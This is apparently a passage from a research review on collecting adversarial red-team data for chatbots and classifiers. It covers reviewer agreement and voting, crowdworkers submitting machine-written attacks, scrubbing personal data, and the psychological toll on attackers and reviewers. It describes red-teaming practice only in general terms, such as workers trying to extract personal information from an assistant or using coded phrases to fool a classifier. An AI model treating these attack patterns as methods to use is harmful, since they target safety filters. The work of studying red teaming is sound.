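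| Check on apparent successes | Classifier errs 5% of the time | Classifier errs 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 real, 48 false (50% false) | 19 real, 49 false (72% false) |
| One reviewer | 38 real, 10 false (20% false) | 15 real, 10 false (39% false) |
| Majority of three | 43 real, 5 false (10% false) | 17 real, 5 false (23% false) |

Review helps a great deal, but with the better classifier, almost a quarter of approved successes are still false after three people have read each one. The requester also loses some real attacks.

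Reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because some messages are harder than others. Suppose one message in ten depends on a coded phrase that none of the reviewers knows, so they all get it wrong. If each is still right 80 percent of the time overall, and their other mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right only 87 percent of the time. Adding more reviewers from the same pool could not raise that above 90 percent. In the extreme case, where all the reviewers get the same messages wrong, the second and third add nothing. Adversarial collection makes this problem more likely, since workers are looking for subtle wording, and a coded phrase that fools a classifier may well fool three people from similar backgrounds. A reviewer with different knowledge would help more than a fourth from the same pool.

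### Outvoting disagreement or keeping it

Majority voting assumes that each message has a right answer and that anyone who disagrees with the majority has made a mistake. There are practical reasons for this, since a filter has to either block a message or let it through, and inconsistent labels make it harder to train. Xu and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis that found that inconsistent labeling was a large source of errors in toxic-comment classifiers.

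Others argue that people can disagree because the same words affect them differently, and that a majority vote then hides the offense felt by minorities. Aroyo and colleagues took this position with DICES, a 2023 dataset that keeps separate safety ratings from a large and varied group of people for each conversation. In the STAR project, Weidinger and colleagues added an arbitration step that treats disagreement as useful information.

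A simple case shows what voting can do. Suppose a message offends every member of a group that makes up a tenth of the reviewer pool, and nobody else. The chance that at least two of three randomly chosen reviewers belong to the group is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The message would therefore be labeled "offensive" less than 3 percent of the time, and less than 1 percent of the time with five reviewers. Extra votes correct random mistakes, but here they make the group more likely to be outvoted.

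Xu and colleagues concede that they may have missed offense to minority groups by selecting test examples based on agreement. Their question about how many people would object partly addresses this, since a reviewer who isn't offended can still report that others would be. But the answers don't identify those people, so a remark that outrages everyone in a group making up 5 percent of the population falls in the same "under 10 percent" category as one that mildly annoys a few people at random.

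The size of the problem in real data is less clear. In STAR, reviewers from the targeted group were nine percentage points more likely than outsiders to find hate speech. That gap is much smaller than it would be if the whole group objected and nobody else did, but it is enough to change many close votes. It also has a consistent direction, which random carelessness wouldn't produce.

A written definition can make disagreement look more like error, but someone still has to choose the definition. Vidgen and colleagues defined hate as abuse directed at characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or gender, and gave annotators a list of 29 identities to focus on. They excluded abuse of men, white people and heterosexuals, so an annotator who labeled such abuse as hate had made a mistake under the guidelines, whatever they believed. This made the dataset clearer, but its agreement scores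 partly measure how well annotators followed the rules.

Whether to outvote a dissenter should depend on the question. A vote or an expert can settle whether a reply contained a home address, because that question has a factual answer, but the question of whether a joke is degrading may not have one. Requesters can test for carelessness by showing reviewers some of the same messages again a week later. A reviewer who gives the same answer both times probably means it, and if people from one group keep giving that answer, the requester has good reason not to discard it. Storing every individual rating takes little space and lets later users choose a different threshold, which they can't do with only the majority label.

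### Harms that reviewers can't judge

Some disagreements between reviewers would disappear if they knew more, but reviewers may also agree only because nobody in the pool knows enough to object. A reply that lists materials and numbered steps for building a bomb looks dangerous to most people, but it might be useless or even impossible to follow. If all three reviewers rate it as very harmful, their agreement shows only that it looked convincing to them.

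Reviewers who judge attacks from the transcript alone can overcount successes, because language models often produce confident details that aren't true. When workers asked Anthropic's assistant for personal information, some of the addresses it gave weren't real, and a reviewer would have had to look them up to know that. Reviewers can also undercount successes, since they might not recognize that a short technical hint would be very useful to a chemist.

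Ganguli and colleagues suggest asking specialist organizations to attack the models in their own fields, or letting workers indicate when judging an attack requires expertise. A requester could also divide the review between ordinary reviewers and specialists. Ordinary reviewers can usually tell whether the assistant refused or tried to help, so specialists would need to read only the cases where it tried, and judge whether the answer would work. Until they do, the requester should label those entries with something like "attempted to help, accuracy unknown," which is reliable and often enough for training an assistant to refuse.

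### Machine-written submissions

Requesters also have to check whether a person wrote the text. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 said they had seen responses written by a large language model. Among those with more than five years of experience, 60 percent said so. The difference could mean that less experienced researchers miss more cases, or that experienced ones have run more studies.

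These figures count researchers who noticed the problem. For the share of workers who caused it, the survey paper cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40 percent used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34 percent of participants on the research platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. Neither figure is specific to adversarial safety work, where the rate could differ. For example, a commercial chatbot may refuse to write hate speech but could easily suggest loaded questions.

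Machine-written submissions do less damage to adversarial data than to an opinion survey, because a machine-written attack can still expose a real weakness in the target model. The main drawbacks are that text from language models tends to be more uniform than text people write, and that a requester could generate it directly for much less than a worker's wage. Machine-written submissions also weaken any claim that the dataset shows how people attack chatbots.

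Researchers detect machine-written responses mostly by guesswork. Of the 44 who had seen such responses, 28 named an AI-like style as a sign and 28 named unusually fast completion. Fourteen noticed that responses from different workers were very similar, and 14 noticed leftover formatting marks. Only five used automated detectors, which the survey paper describes as unreliable, especially when someone has paraphrased the text or written part of it. Checking speed at least identifies careless work, whatever its source, but it would also flag a person using a template.

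Acting on such signs will punish some honest workers. Suppose 100 of 300 workers paste in machine-written text, and a requester's test catches 80 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the others. The test will flag 80 workers correctly and 20 wrongly, so one in five flagged workers did nothing wrong. In the survey, 17 of the 44 researchers had rejected submissions and 17 had blocked workers. Requesters can instead set doubtful entries aside and still pay for them. Eleven of the researchers had set such data aside, but the paper doesn't report how many of them still paid.

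Precautions against machine-written text may also fail. About three quarters of the researchers who had expected it took precautions, most often warnings and attention checks, and still found it. Some disabled copying and pasting, which makes cheating more tedious but doesn't prevent it. Nine of the 44 had learned about it because workers told them. Requesters could encourage workers to do this by saying clearly what help is allowed and promising that nobody will lose pay for disclosing what they used.

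Reviewers can use language models too. If three reviewers paste the same conversation into the same chatbot and copy its verdict, their ratings would show high agreement, but the requester would have paid three people for one opinion. The survey covered free-text answers, so it doesn't show how often reviewers do this. Asking them to point to the sentence that decided their rating would make a copied verdict easier to question.

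### Removing personal data

The last check before release protects people whose details appear in the data. Ganguli and colleagues told workers not to enter personal information about themselves, but found a cluster of 916 attacks in which workers tried to get personal information out of the assistant. The conversations included addresses, phone numbers, and passport and Social Security numbers, some written by workers and some by the assistant.

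The researchers searched for Social Security numbers with a regular expression, a pattern that finds text by its format, such as three digits, two digits and four digits separated by hyphens. They checked a sample of the matches and found that some of the information was invented. Since they couldn't easily check whether a number was real, they removed every matching conversation from the public dataset.

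This method is quick and cautious, but it can flag harmless numbers that have the same format as private ones, and it can miss names, which have no fixed format, and phone numbers spelled out in words. Removing whole conversations also discards many of the attacks that show how an assistant leaks private data, which a privacy filter would need to learn from. Replacing only the sensitive text avoids that loss. Vidgen and colleagues did this with the public datasets they used to train their first model, substituting a marker for each username and web address.

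Workers' identities also need protection. Both teams published an arbitrary identifier with each entry so that other researchers could study repetition and individual bias. Vidgen and colleagues used these identifiers to test their second-round model on annotators it hadn't been trained on, and its performance, which had been good, dropped substantially. But the identifiers also link everything one person wrote. If a worker mentions their town in one conversation and their job in another, a reader can put the two together, even though a format-based filter would find nothing to remove in either.

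## What exposure does to workers

Workers who attack a chatbot both write and read harmful text, while reviewers only read it. The two tasks could affect workers differently, so a reassuring result for one may not hold for the other.

### Writing, reading and reviewing

People who attack a classifier get back only a label, so the strain they face comes mostly from writing. The hate-speech annotators hired by Vidgen and colleagues knew their text would train a filter, but they had still written it, and the task required them to write it well. Writing such text could lead to moral injury, the distress of doing or witnessing something that violates one's own values. Guilt and shame are typical signs.

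A chatbot also exposes workers to replies they can't predict, so someone who asks about a tolerable subject can still get an answer they find intolerable. Anthropic's workers compared two replies at every turn, which meant reading 40 replies in a full task. Workers may also feel responsible for a vile reply after spending several turns trying to get it.

Reviewers have less reason than writers to feel guilty, but they don't choose the subject, and they may read one bad conversation after another. Ganguli and colleagues treated reviewing as potentially the riskier job because reviewers read harmful conversations that someone else had written. Other researchers worry more about the writers. No known study has compared the effects of the two jobs.

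### The survey of Anthropic's reviewers

The most reassuring evidence comes from a survey Ganguli and colleagues sent to their reviewers. It asked them to rate, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very), how strongly the tasks they had just completed made them feel each of ten emotions.

| Positive feeling | Average | Negative feeling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 1.73 | Upset | 0.31 |
| Active | 1.33 | Ashamed | 0.24 |
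| Alert | 1.02 | Nervous | 0.24 |
| Determined | 0.98 | Afraid | 0.24 |
| Inspired | 0.92 | Hostile | 0.16 |

Some reviewers also left friendly comments. One called the tasks fun, and another offered to do more.

Workers reported weak negative feelings, but their positive feelings were also weak. The three highest averages were for feeling attentive, active and alert, which are closer to concentration than to pleasure. Someone reading a threat carefully could truthfully report all three. The ten questions also didn't cover sleep, unwanted memories or other effects that might appear a week later.

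Averages can hide one person's distress. The researchers received 49 responses from a pool of 15 people, so an average of 0.31 for "upset" means the ratings added up to about 15 points. That total could come from 15 responses that each reported being slightly upset, or from one reviewer who answered four times and was very upset nearly every time.

The survey was optional. The researchers sent it by hand through the group's Slack channel, at first after every ten tasks (100 conversations). A reviewer who hated the work could have quit before the first survey or ignored the survey. The published responses do not include names, but people who wanted more work from the same researchers may have hesitated to complain.

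A bigger limitation is that the survey covered only reviewing. The reviewers were Upwork freelancers who were paid by the hour, were in daily contact with the research staff, and could skip a conversation after seeing a preview. Nearly all the attackers came from Mechanical Turk. The paper reports that the attackers enjoyed their task and had no significant negative emotions, but it describes a well-being survey only for reviewers, so the claim about attackers seems to rest on informal feedback.

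Even if none of the 15 reviewers was harmed, the group was too small to rule out fairly common harm. If the work harmed 18 percent of the people who did it, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that no one in a group of 15 was harmed.

### Feeling worse for doing well

People who do this work for a living have described it less positively. Between June and August 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labeled data or red teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22, for *AURA* (2024). They found that the better someone was at red teaming a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce something harmful.

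The word "could" is important because the finding comes from what people said in their own words. The researchers didn't measure anyone's skill or guilt, or report how many people felt this way. Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red teaming. Five of the nine and six of the seven also moderated content or labeled data, so some of their distress may have come from that work.

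One worker described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talked, then taking that language back to the team. Outside work, two survey respondents kept going over past decisions, with intrusive thoughts and guilt. Another worker liked using a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring not to have written them. This last account comes from one person, but it suggests that writing an attack may be harder on someone than sending the same attack and reading the reply.

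The survey results were milder than the interview accounts. Respondents rated their sleep at 3.46 out of 5 on average, between fair and good. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point scale. Respondents with more hours of exposure a week tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.36), as did those with longer unbroken stretches (0.43). Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in sleep that each accounts for, about 13 percent for weekly hours and about 18 percent for unbroken stretches. Long hours in a stressful job could affect sleep whatever the material. These figures also cover all 67 respondents, most of whom had never done any red teaming.

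Zhang and colleagues recruited participants partly through technology companies and their contractors. All but one of the survey respondents were full-time employees or contractors, so the study has little bearing on people who do occasional tasks on Mechanical Turk.

### Can pretending cause harm?

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red teaming carries risks that moderation doesn't, because red-teamers help to create harmful content, often by playing a malicious person, while moderators mostly observe it. The paper bases this argument on research into other kinds of work and includes no new data.

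There is evidence that taking part in harm can affect people more than seeing it. US veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), even after researchers accounted for the veterans' exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have higher rates of depression and anxiety.

Red-teamers know they're talking to software, but Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which that knowledge didn't prevent stress. Researchers repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study in virtual reality, asking participants to give a virtual learner an electric shock whenever she answered a question incorrectly. The participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker, but still present, when they communicated with her only by text.

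Roleplay may also affect people's ordinary lives. Some actors who played depressed or dying patients for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms, and others had nightmares about what happened to their characters.

Typing messages to a chatbot is very different from killing. The virtual reality experiment is a much closer comparison, but it found stress during the session, which doesn't show that anyone would feel worse a month later. The virtual learner also appeared to suffer, whereas a chatbot explaining how to cheat a pensioner seems more like an accomplice than a victim. A worker who spends an hour bullying the bot is in a situation closer to the experiment.

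Much crowd work doesn't involve playing a character. Someone who repeatedly asks for an insult that starts with a different letter is probably more bored than immersed. If the argument is right, a study should find harm more common among people who stay in character for long periods than among those who ask loaded questions as themselves.

Pendse and colleagues write that red-teamers report nightmares, impaired sleep and symptoms of PTSD, citing press accounts and the study by Zhang and colleagues. But Zhang and colleagues report their sleep and nightmare results for content workers in general, and they found that nightmares were rare.

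The Microsoft Research essay *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes the strain in more detail. It divides the job into taking on an adversary's persona, inventing a plan that person might use, and judging the output. The persona can also be a vulnerable user, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice, and a worker with that history wouldn't be pretending. The essay compares the possible effect of repeatedly breaking rules for a good cause to the "loss of self" sometimes seen in undercover police.

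Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that there is "little empirical research about the psychological impact of AI red-teaming." They also question a claim that a red-teaming event at DEF CON was safe because nobody used the therapists on call. People who need help may not ask for it, especially from someone they've never met.

These three publications overlap. Jina Suh, a psychology and technology researcher, is an author of all three, and the two later ones draw on the same interviews. She also helped organize a workshop on the subject. In the workshop proposal, *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Shaw and colleagues (2024) note that few if any studies in their field had investigated red teaming itself. They expect the hazards to vary widely with how organizations employ people.

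No known study from 2025 or 2026 measures psychological symptoms specifically in people who attack AI models. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes paid online annotators who read text designed to be plausibly hateful and answered questions about their own lives. Several disclosed discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility. The study treats the emotional effort as a burden on workers. These disclosures show that text invented for research can resemble something the reader has lived through, though they don't measure distress.

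### What is known about content moderators

Researchers have measured symptoms in content moderators, who decide whether material can stay on a platform. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators, recruiting mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 data labelers and tech-support workers who didn't expect to see distressing material. The Seattle participants had clinical interviews as well as questionnaires.

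| Result | International moderators | Seattle moderators | Seattle labelers and tech support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | Not assessed | 5.3% | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | Not assessed | 15.8% | 0% |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms, by questionnaire | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
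| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

Five of the 19 Seattle moderators had probable PTSD according to the questionnaire, but interviewers diagnosed it in only one. A quarter of moderators can therefore pass a screening cutoff without a quarter of them having PTSD. The Seattle groups also didn't differ significantly on the PTSD or depression questionnaires.

Interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe than the other workers', but this is partly a result of the method. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people who had experienced a qualifying trauma, which could include repeated exposure to disturbing content at work. All 19 moderators qualified, but only one of the 26 other workers did. On a scale that runs to 80, the moderators averaged about 5 and the other workers averaged 0.04, which would be the average if the one who qualified scored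 1 and the rest were counted as zero.

The study also describes moderators as eight times more likely to have a current mood disorder. That ratio is based on three moderators who had one and nobody in the comparison group who did. If the three cases had been distributed at random among the 45 people, all three would have been moderators about 7 percent of the time.

The researchers also did not assess anyone before they started moderating. In the Seattle sample, 57.9 percent of moderators had experienced major depression at some point in their lives, compared with 26.9 percent of the other workers, but some of those episodes may have come before the job. The comparison group had problems of its own, including more hazardous drinking, and customer support can be stressful work.

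### How much exposure matters

Gauthier and colleagues found that the hours moderators spent on distressing content did not significantly predict PTSD or depression. But most moderators spent similar amounts of time on it, often two or three hours a day, so the study was unlikely to detect an effect of longer exposure. How moderators felt about their workplace was more closely related to depression. The strongest predictor of both conditions was frequent negative thoughts about oneself, which are hard to interpret as a cause because they are also part of depression.

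Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, did find a relationship between exposure and distress. They surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company, and 24.4 percent reported moderate to severe distress. On a 40-point scale, people who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often, so the two less-exposed groups differed by only about 0.2 points.

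This is mildly encouraging for people who do an occasional attack task. However, the survey asked how often moderators saw content they themselves found distressing. Moderators who were already struggling might find more content distressing, which would produce the same pattern even if everyone saw identical material.

Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said the change had improved their well-being. Spence and DeMarco also report that 34.6 percent of moderators in earlier research had moderate to severe distress. Pendse and colleagues cite 93.1 percent from an earlier survey led by Spence, but 34.6 percent is safer to use because Spence co-wrote the paper that reports it.

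### Where the comparison fits

Moderation is more like reviewing than attacking. Moderators and reviewers both read a stream of material they didn't choose, and both see a lot of hate speech, which 76.9 percent of the moderators surveyed by Spence and DeMarco had encountered. If repeated exposure is what harms moderators, reviewers may be at risk too.

But moderators also see photographs and videos of real people being hurt. About two thirds of the international moderators Gauthier and colleagues surveyed had handled material showing the physical or sexual abuse of children. Much of the research on protecting moderators concerns pictures, including *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026). This research may not apply to someone reading a chatbot's insults.

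The diagnosis of PTSD may not fit this work well either. The standard psychiatric manual's definition of trauma includes repeated exposure at work to distressing details of traumatic events, including through electronic media. A chatbot's description of an assault that never happened fits that definition awkwardly, and an insult fits it even less. A worker could become depressed, anxious or ashamed without meeting the definition, so a study that counted only PTSD could miss most of the harm.

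Writing harmful content could be easier or harder on workers than viewing it. Attackers usually choose their subjects, can treat the work as a puzzle, and know that no real person is suffering in the conversation. But they succeed by creating something vile, whereas moderators can feel good about removing it. Research on moderators can't show which of these differences matters more.

Job titles are a poor guide to exposure. The data labelers in Seattle didn't expect to see anything upsetting, but Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan data labeler, told AFP (2025) that the work meant spending whole days looking at dead bodies and crime scenes, and zooming in on wounds to outline them for an AI system. The exposure he describes is closer to a moderator's, though his account doesn't show how common such work is or how it affects people.

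### Casual workers and full-time staff

Apart from the 50 or so prolific workers, Anthropic's attackers averaged 28 attacks each, which would take less than three hours at ten an hour. The international moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing content, so a typical occasional attacker's total exposure would be about the same as a moderator's in one day.

By the earlier estimate, the prolific workers spent about 62 hours each, or roughly 21 of those moderator days. Each made about 620 attacks and could have read nearly 5,000 replies. Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed red-teamers whose median exposure was 15 hours a week. At that rate, a red-teamer would reach 62 hours in about a month, and the exposure would continue after that.

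Lasting harm seems unlikely for most people who do a few tasks, because they see text, have some choice of subject, and spend little time on it. This judgment is based on indirect evidence, since no known study has followed these workers afterwards. But one conversation about suicide could badly upset someone who has recently lost a friend, and the requester might never hear about it.

An hour of exposure may also harm casual workers more than employees. In the international sample, moderators who had told fewer people about their work had more severe symptoms of depression and, among those who had experienced trauma, of PTSD. Someone working alone on a platform may have nobody to tell. This doesn't prove that talking helps, because people who feel bad may also withdraw from others. But it is a reason not to assume that short tasks are harmless to casual workers just because employees cope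 with longer ones.

Prolific workers are the most worrying group on a crowdwork platform. They can build up as much exposure as a part-time employee while a requester still thinks of them as doing odd tasks. Averages across the whole crowd will hide their exposure because most workers do so little.

Full-time red-teamers are a greater concern because their exposure continues and some have described guilt and intrusive thoughts. But a survey of nine people is too small to estimate how common these problems are. Surveys of current staff can also understate the problems because they miss people who found the work unbearable and left. They can also overstate them, since unhappy workers may be more willing to answer a survey about their well-being.

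### What study would settle it

A useful study of crowdworkers would start before anyone saw the material. Researchers could measure mood, sleep, shame and intrusive thoughts, then randomly assign people to three groups with equal pay and hours. The first group would write attacks and read a chatbot's replies. Each person in the second group would read the conversations of a partner in the first. The third group would write to a chatbot about harmless subjects.

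Comparing the attackers with their partners would show the added effect of writing the attacks, because both would have read the same text. Comparing the partners with the people writing about harmless subjects would give an estimate of the effect of reading that text. Another group could send prepared attacks, to test whether the work is easier for people who didn't write them.

Researchers would need to repeat the measurements after a week, a month and three months, and interview people who scored above a clinical cutoff. Participants would need to be free to stop at any time without losing pay. The researchers would also have to keep following those who stopped and count them in their original group. Otherwise the people most upset by the work would drop out of the results.

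The study would have to be large. Suppose 5 percent of the harmless-writing group and 10 percent of the attackers scored above a cutoff after a month. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Three groups would require about 1,300 people, four times the number who wrote all of Anthropic's attacks.

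Random assignment would be difficult for permanent jobs. Researchers could instead follow new red-teamers from before their first day, alongside new employees doing other work at the same company, and keep contacting those who leave. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* tracked moderators for 18 months, which shows that following such workers for that long is feasible. The moderators were in a psychological support program during that time, so changes in their well-being could reflect the program as well as the work. A study of red-teamers would need to record what support each person used and how many hours they spent writing attacks, reading replies and reviewing other people's work.

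## Protecting workers during collection

Before collection begins, requesters have to decide how to protect workers. Two of the collections have documented safeguards, and three other publications give advice. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) gives guidelines for research teams. Zhang and colleagues drew eight recommendations from their survey and interviews, then discussed them with 14 content workers. Pendse and colleagues adapted the habits of actors, therapists, war photographers and moderators.

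| Source | Before the work | During the work | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues (used) | Test assignment, onboarding session, half a day of training | Daily meeting, live messages to the experts | Feedback after each round |
| Ganguli and colleagues (used) | Specific warnings | Choice of topic for attackers, preview and skip button for reviewers, suggested breaks | Slack group and survey, for reviewers only |
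| Kirk and colleagues (advice) | Briefing on the likely risks | Regular check-ins, less exposure | Psychological support, debriefing |
| Zhang and colleagues (advice) | Honest account of the psychological impact, training | Adjustable tools, contact with colleagues | Flexible support, news of what the work achieved |
| Pendse and colleagues (advice) | Rituals for starting a session | Varied assignments, watching for personal warning signs | Stepping out of the role, talking with peers |

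Neither project had a comparison group that worked without the safeguards, so neither can show how much any safeguard helped. The three sets of advice weren't experiments either. The 14 workers could say whether a recommendation sounded useful, but their opinions can't show whether it improved anyone's health. Most of the existing experiments are on moderators, many of whom were looking at images.

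### Warnings, consent and screening

Ganguli and colleagues based their safeguards partly on informal interviews with people who had protected workers from harmful content at large technology companies. They found these people through professional contacts. On the interviewees' advice, the instructions for attackers and reviewers described the work, its purpose and the kinds of content to expect.

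A specific warning is more useful than a general one because people's limits differ. Someone who doesn't mind insults may not want to read about suicide, and they can't tell from the phrase "offensive content" whether they will have to. Recruiters don't always give specific warnings. One worker described their own team's job description to Zhang and colleagues as "absurdly vague" about the work and its impact.

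It is less clear whether warnings make people feel better. Writing about readers of research papers, Kirk and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment for the concern that trigger warnings can reinforce harm, but think the benefits of clear signposting probably outweigh it. A warning also gives workers a chance to turn the job down, and a study that measured only the mood of those who continued would not capture that benefit.

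Consent can also become outdated. In the first round of the hate-speech project, annotators invented their own material. By the fourth, each had a target identity and was searching hateful forums for ideas. Vidgen and colleagues say they provided care and supervision for this, but someone who agreed to make up sentences might refuse to search hateful forums. A requester should ask for consent again whenever the work changes.

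Screening is harder to do fairly. A rule against hiring anyone with a painful history of abuse could have excluded 11 of the 20 hate-speech annotators, who had been targets of online abuse themselves. Some of them were probably among the best at recognizing subtle hate. The rule would also have required them to disclose their history to an employer. A worker whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed suggested asking new people what they're comfortable with and offering other assignments, which doesn't require anyone to explain why.

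Google's researchers also assured LaMDA's participants that what they typed would not be attached to them personally. This could ease a participant's fear that a colleague will one day read a racist message they wrote and take it as their opinion. It can't do much about guilt, since participants still know what they wrote. To keep the promise when publishing the data, the requester has to check the text for personal details as well as remove names.

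### Choosing a topic, or skipping one

Anthropic let its red-team workers choose topics within their own tolerance for risk. This cost nothing and took effect before they were exposed to harmful content, but it gave them no control over the assistant's replies.

Reviewers couldn't choose in the same way because other people had already written the conversations. Ganguli and colleagues therefore built a preview window that showed reviewers some of the harmful text and let them open the whole conversation or go on to the next one. The paper doesn't report how often reviewers skipped conversations or compare them with reviewers who lacked the preview, so the preview's effect on their well-being is unknown.

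A preview of a conversation's opening lines works only if reviewers can skip the conversation without losing pay. Anthropic's reviewers could, because they earned an hourly wage. A reviewer paid by the conversation would lose money with every skip, and might reasonably decide to read something they'd rather not. The preview can also mislead, since a conversation may open with a harmless question and turn violent three messages later. A short content label, such as "describes self-harm," would be safer.

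### Breaks, time limits and rotation

Ganguli and colleagues suggested that workers take breaks between sessions, go for a walk, have tea with a friend, practice mindfulness, set a schedule to limit their exposure, and alternate this work with less harmful tasks on the platform. Workers did not have to follow this advice and could take on more sets whenever they liked, as the prolific attackers did.

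Most of the attackers were also paid by the set, so they earned nothing during breaks. At $15 an hour, a ten-minute break costs a worker $2.50. Requesters who want workers to rest can include breaks in the paid time.

Experiments on break activities have had mixed results. *HateBuffer*, a 2025 study of hate-speech moderation, summarizes two of them. In one, people labeling videos of car accidents had fewer negative emotions if they watched scenery or baby animals during breaks. In the other, cute and relaxing pictures had no positive effect on people moderating text about sexism, racism and threats, a task much closer to red teaming. The pictures may have failed because people can keep thinking about a text while looking at them, but differences in participants or measures could also explain the conflicting results.

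The most relevant evidence on time limits comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that people with long unbroken stretches of exposure tended to sleep worse. That is a reason to limit session length as well as the weekly total, though a correlation can't show that shorter sessions would improve sleep. Pendse and colleagues cite war photographers' comparison of distressing material to radiation, whose harm depends on the dose, but don't suggest what a safe dose would be.

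Pendse and colleagues also recommend giving red-teamers varied projects. They take the idea from research on social workers, who can lose compassion when their work becomes routine or seems to achieve little. That argument concerns boredom and futility more than exposure. Moving someone from racist abuse to violent threats varies the work but gives no relief from harmful material. Adversarial collections also need harmless examples, so a better option is for workers to spend part of the week writing those.

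### Softening the material

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarizes several experiments that changed how images and videos looked to moderators. Turning images gray and blurring them led to more positive emotional responses without making moderators less accurate. Distress fell further when people could uncover parts of a blurred image as needed. With video, gray and blurred versions kept accuracy about the same, while viewers found a cartoon effect helpful for reducing negative emotions.

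*Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) points out that blurring an image often hides what a moderator needs to judge it. *But Who Protects the Moderators?* (2018) proposed testing how blurring affects accuracy, ease of use and workers' comfort by giving Mechanical Turk workers a mix of blurred and clear images.

None of this transfers directly to text. Blurring a picture removes part of the shock because a picture can shock someone before they understand it. A hateful sentence harms readers through its meaning, which they have to understand to judge the sentence.

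Park and colleagues built a tool that covers the name of the targeted group in hateful comments with a gray box and replaces offensive expressions with milder ones. In the full version, a moderator can click to see the original. They divided 80 people into four groups of 20, and everyone judged the same 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. One group saw the original text, one saw it with the targets covered, one saw it with milder wording, and one had the full tool.

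The groups did not differ in negative emotion or fatigue afterwards, but in interviews people described the tool as a buffer that gave them time to prepare, and said it helped keep hateful opinions from becoming normal to them. Accuracy was between 75 and 80 percent in every group. The two groups that saw milder wording caught slightly more hateful comments.

The study is a weak test of long-term protection. With 20 people in each group, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The session lasted an hour, and only 11 of the 80 participants had moderation experience. A tool that helps a little each day could easily show no effect under those conditions. The interviews justify further testing, but people who have just used a new tool may describe it generously.

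People using a tool that softened the wording of comments rated them as less hateful, which makes sense because they were reading milder words. In an adversarial collection, a reviewer rating a softened attack from 0 to 4 would probably give a lower score too, and the training data would then understate the harm. The requester could have reviewers give a yes-or-no verdict on the softened version and reveal the original only when they need to rate severity.

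The other problem is identifying which words to soften. In the experiment, human annotators had already marked the targets and offensive expressions, and two researchers had chosen the best of a language model's replacements. Successful attacks on a classifier contain few obviously offensive words, and software that could reliably find the offensive part would have detected the attack. Kirk and colleagues also warn that hiding words may interfere with annotation. Softening therefore seems best suited to crude abuse, which reviewers see often but is rarely the most valuable part of the data.

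Kirk and colleagues suggest easier ways to reduce exposure. Engineers can build and test their software on dummy text and switch to the real data only when they're ready to train. Researchers can also use active learning, in which a model picks the examples whose labels would improve it most, so people need to label fewer.

### After a session

Actors use a routine called de-roling to leave a character behind. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers imagine the malicious user as a separate person they work alongside, or use a different account and chat program for attacks. De-roling can also be done as a group through debriefing, where people talk about how it felt to play the part. Pendse and colleagues cite no test of either practice on red-teamers. The routines take little effort, and they are better suited to people who play a character for hours than to people who ask a few loaded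 questions.

Kirk and colleagues use "debriefing" differently, to mean a meeting at the end of a project where the coordinators explain what the research should achieve and everyone can discuss what went wrong. Several workers told Zhang and colleagues that it helped to learn what their work had accomplished. A requester could send every attacker a short message listing the weaknesses the developers fixed. This is one of the few forms of aftercare that would reach hundreds of people on Mechanical Turk.

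Ganguli and colleagues limited reviewing to a small group of Upwork workers so that reviewers could support one another. Reviewers could ask the research staff questions and talk about work or anything else in the group's Slack channel.

The channel had two weaknesses. The staff encouraged people to share interesting dialogues there, so a reviewer who had skipped a conversation might still come across it in a colleague's post. The people paying for the work were also reading the messages. Pendse and colleagues report that many moderators don't trust counselors provided by their employer, because they fear the company will find out what they say. A second channel with no staff and a rule against posting examples would deal with both problems.

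There is some evidence that contact with coworkers helps. Pendse and colleagues describe a survey in which moderators who talked to coworkers had significantly lower distress, as did those who had mental health services available. Using the services made no significant difference. Counseling may still help, because people usually seek it when they feel bad, which can hide any benefit in a survey taken at one point in time.

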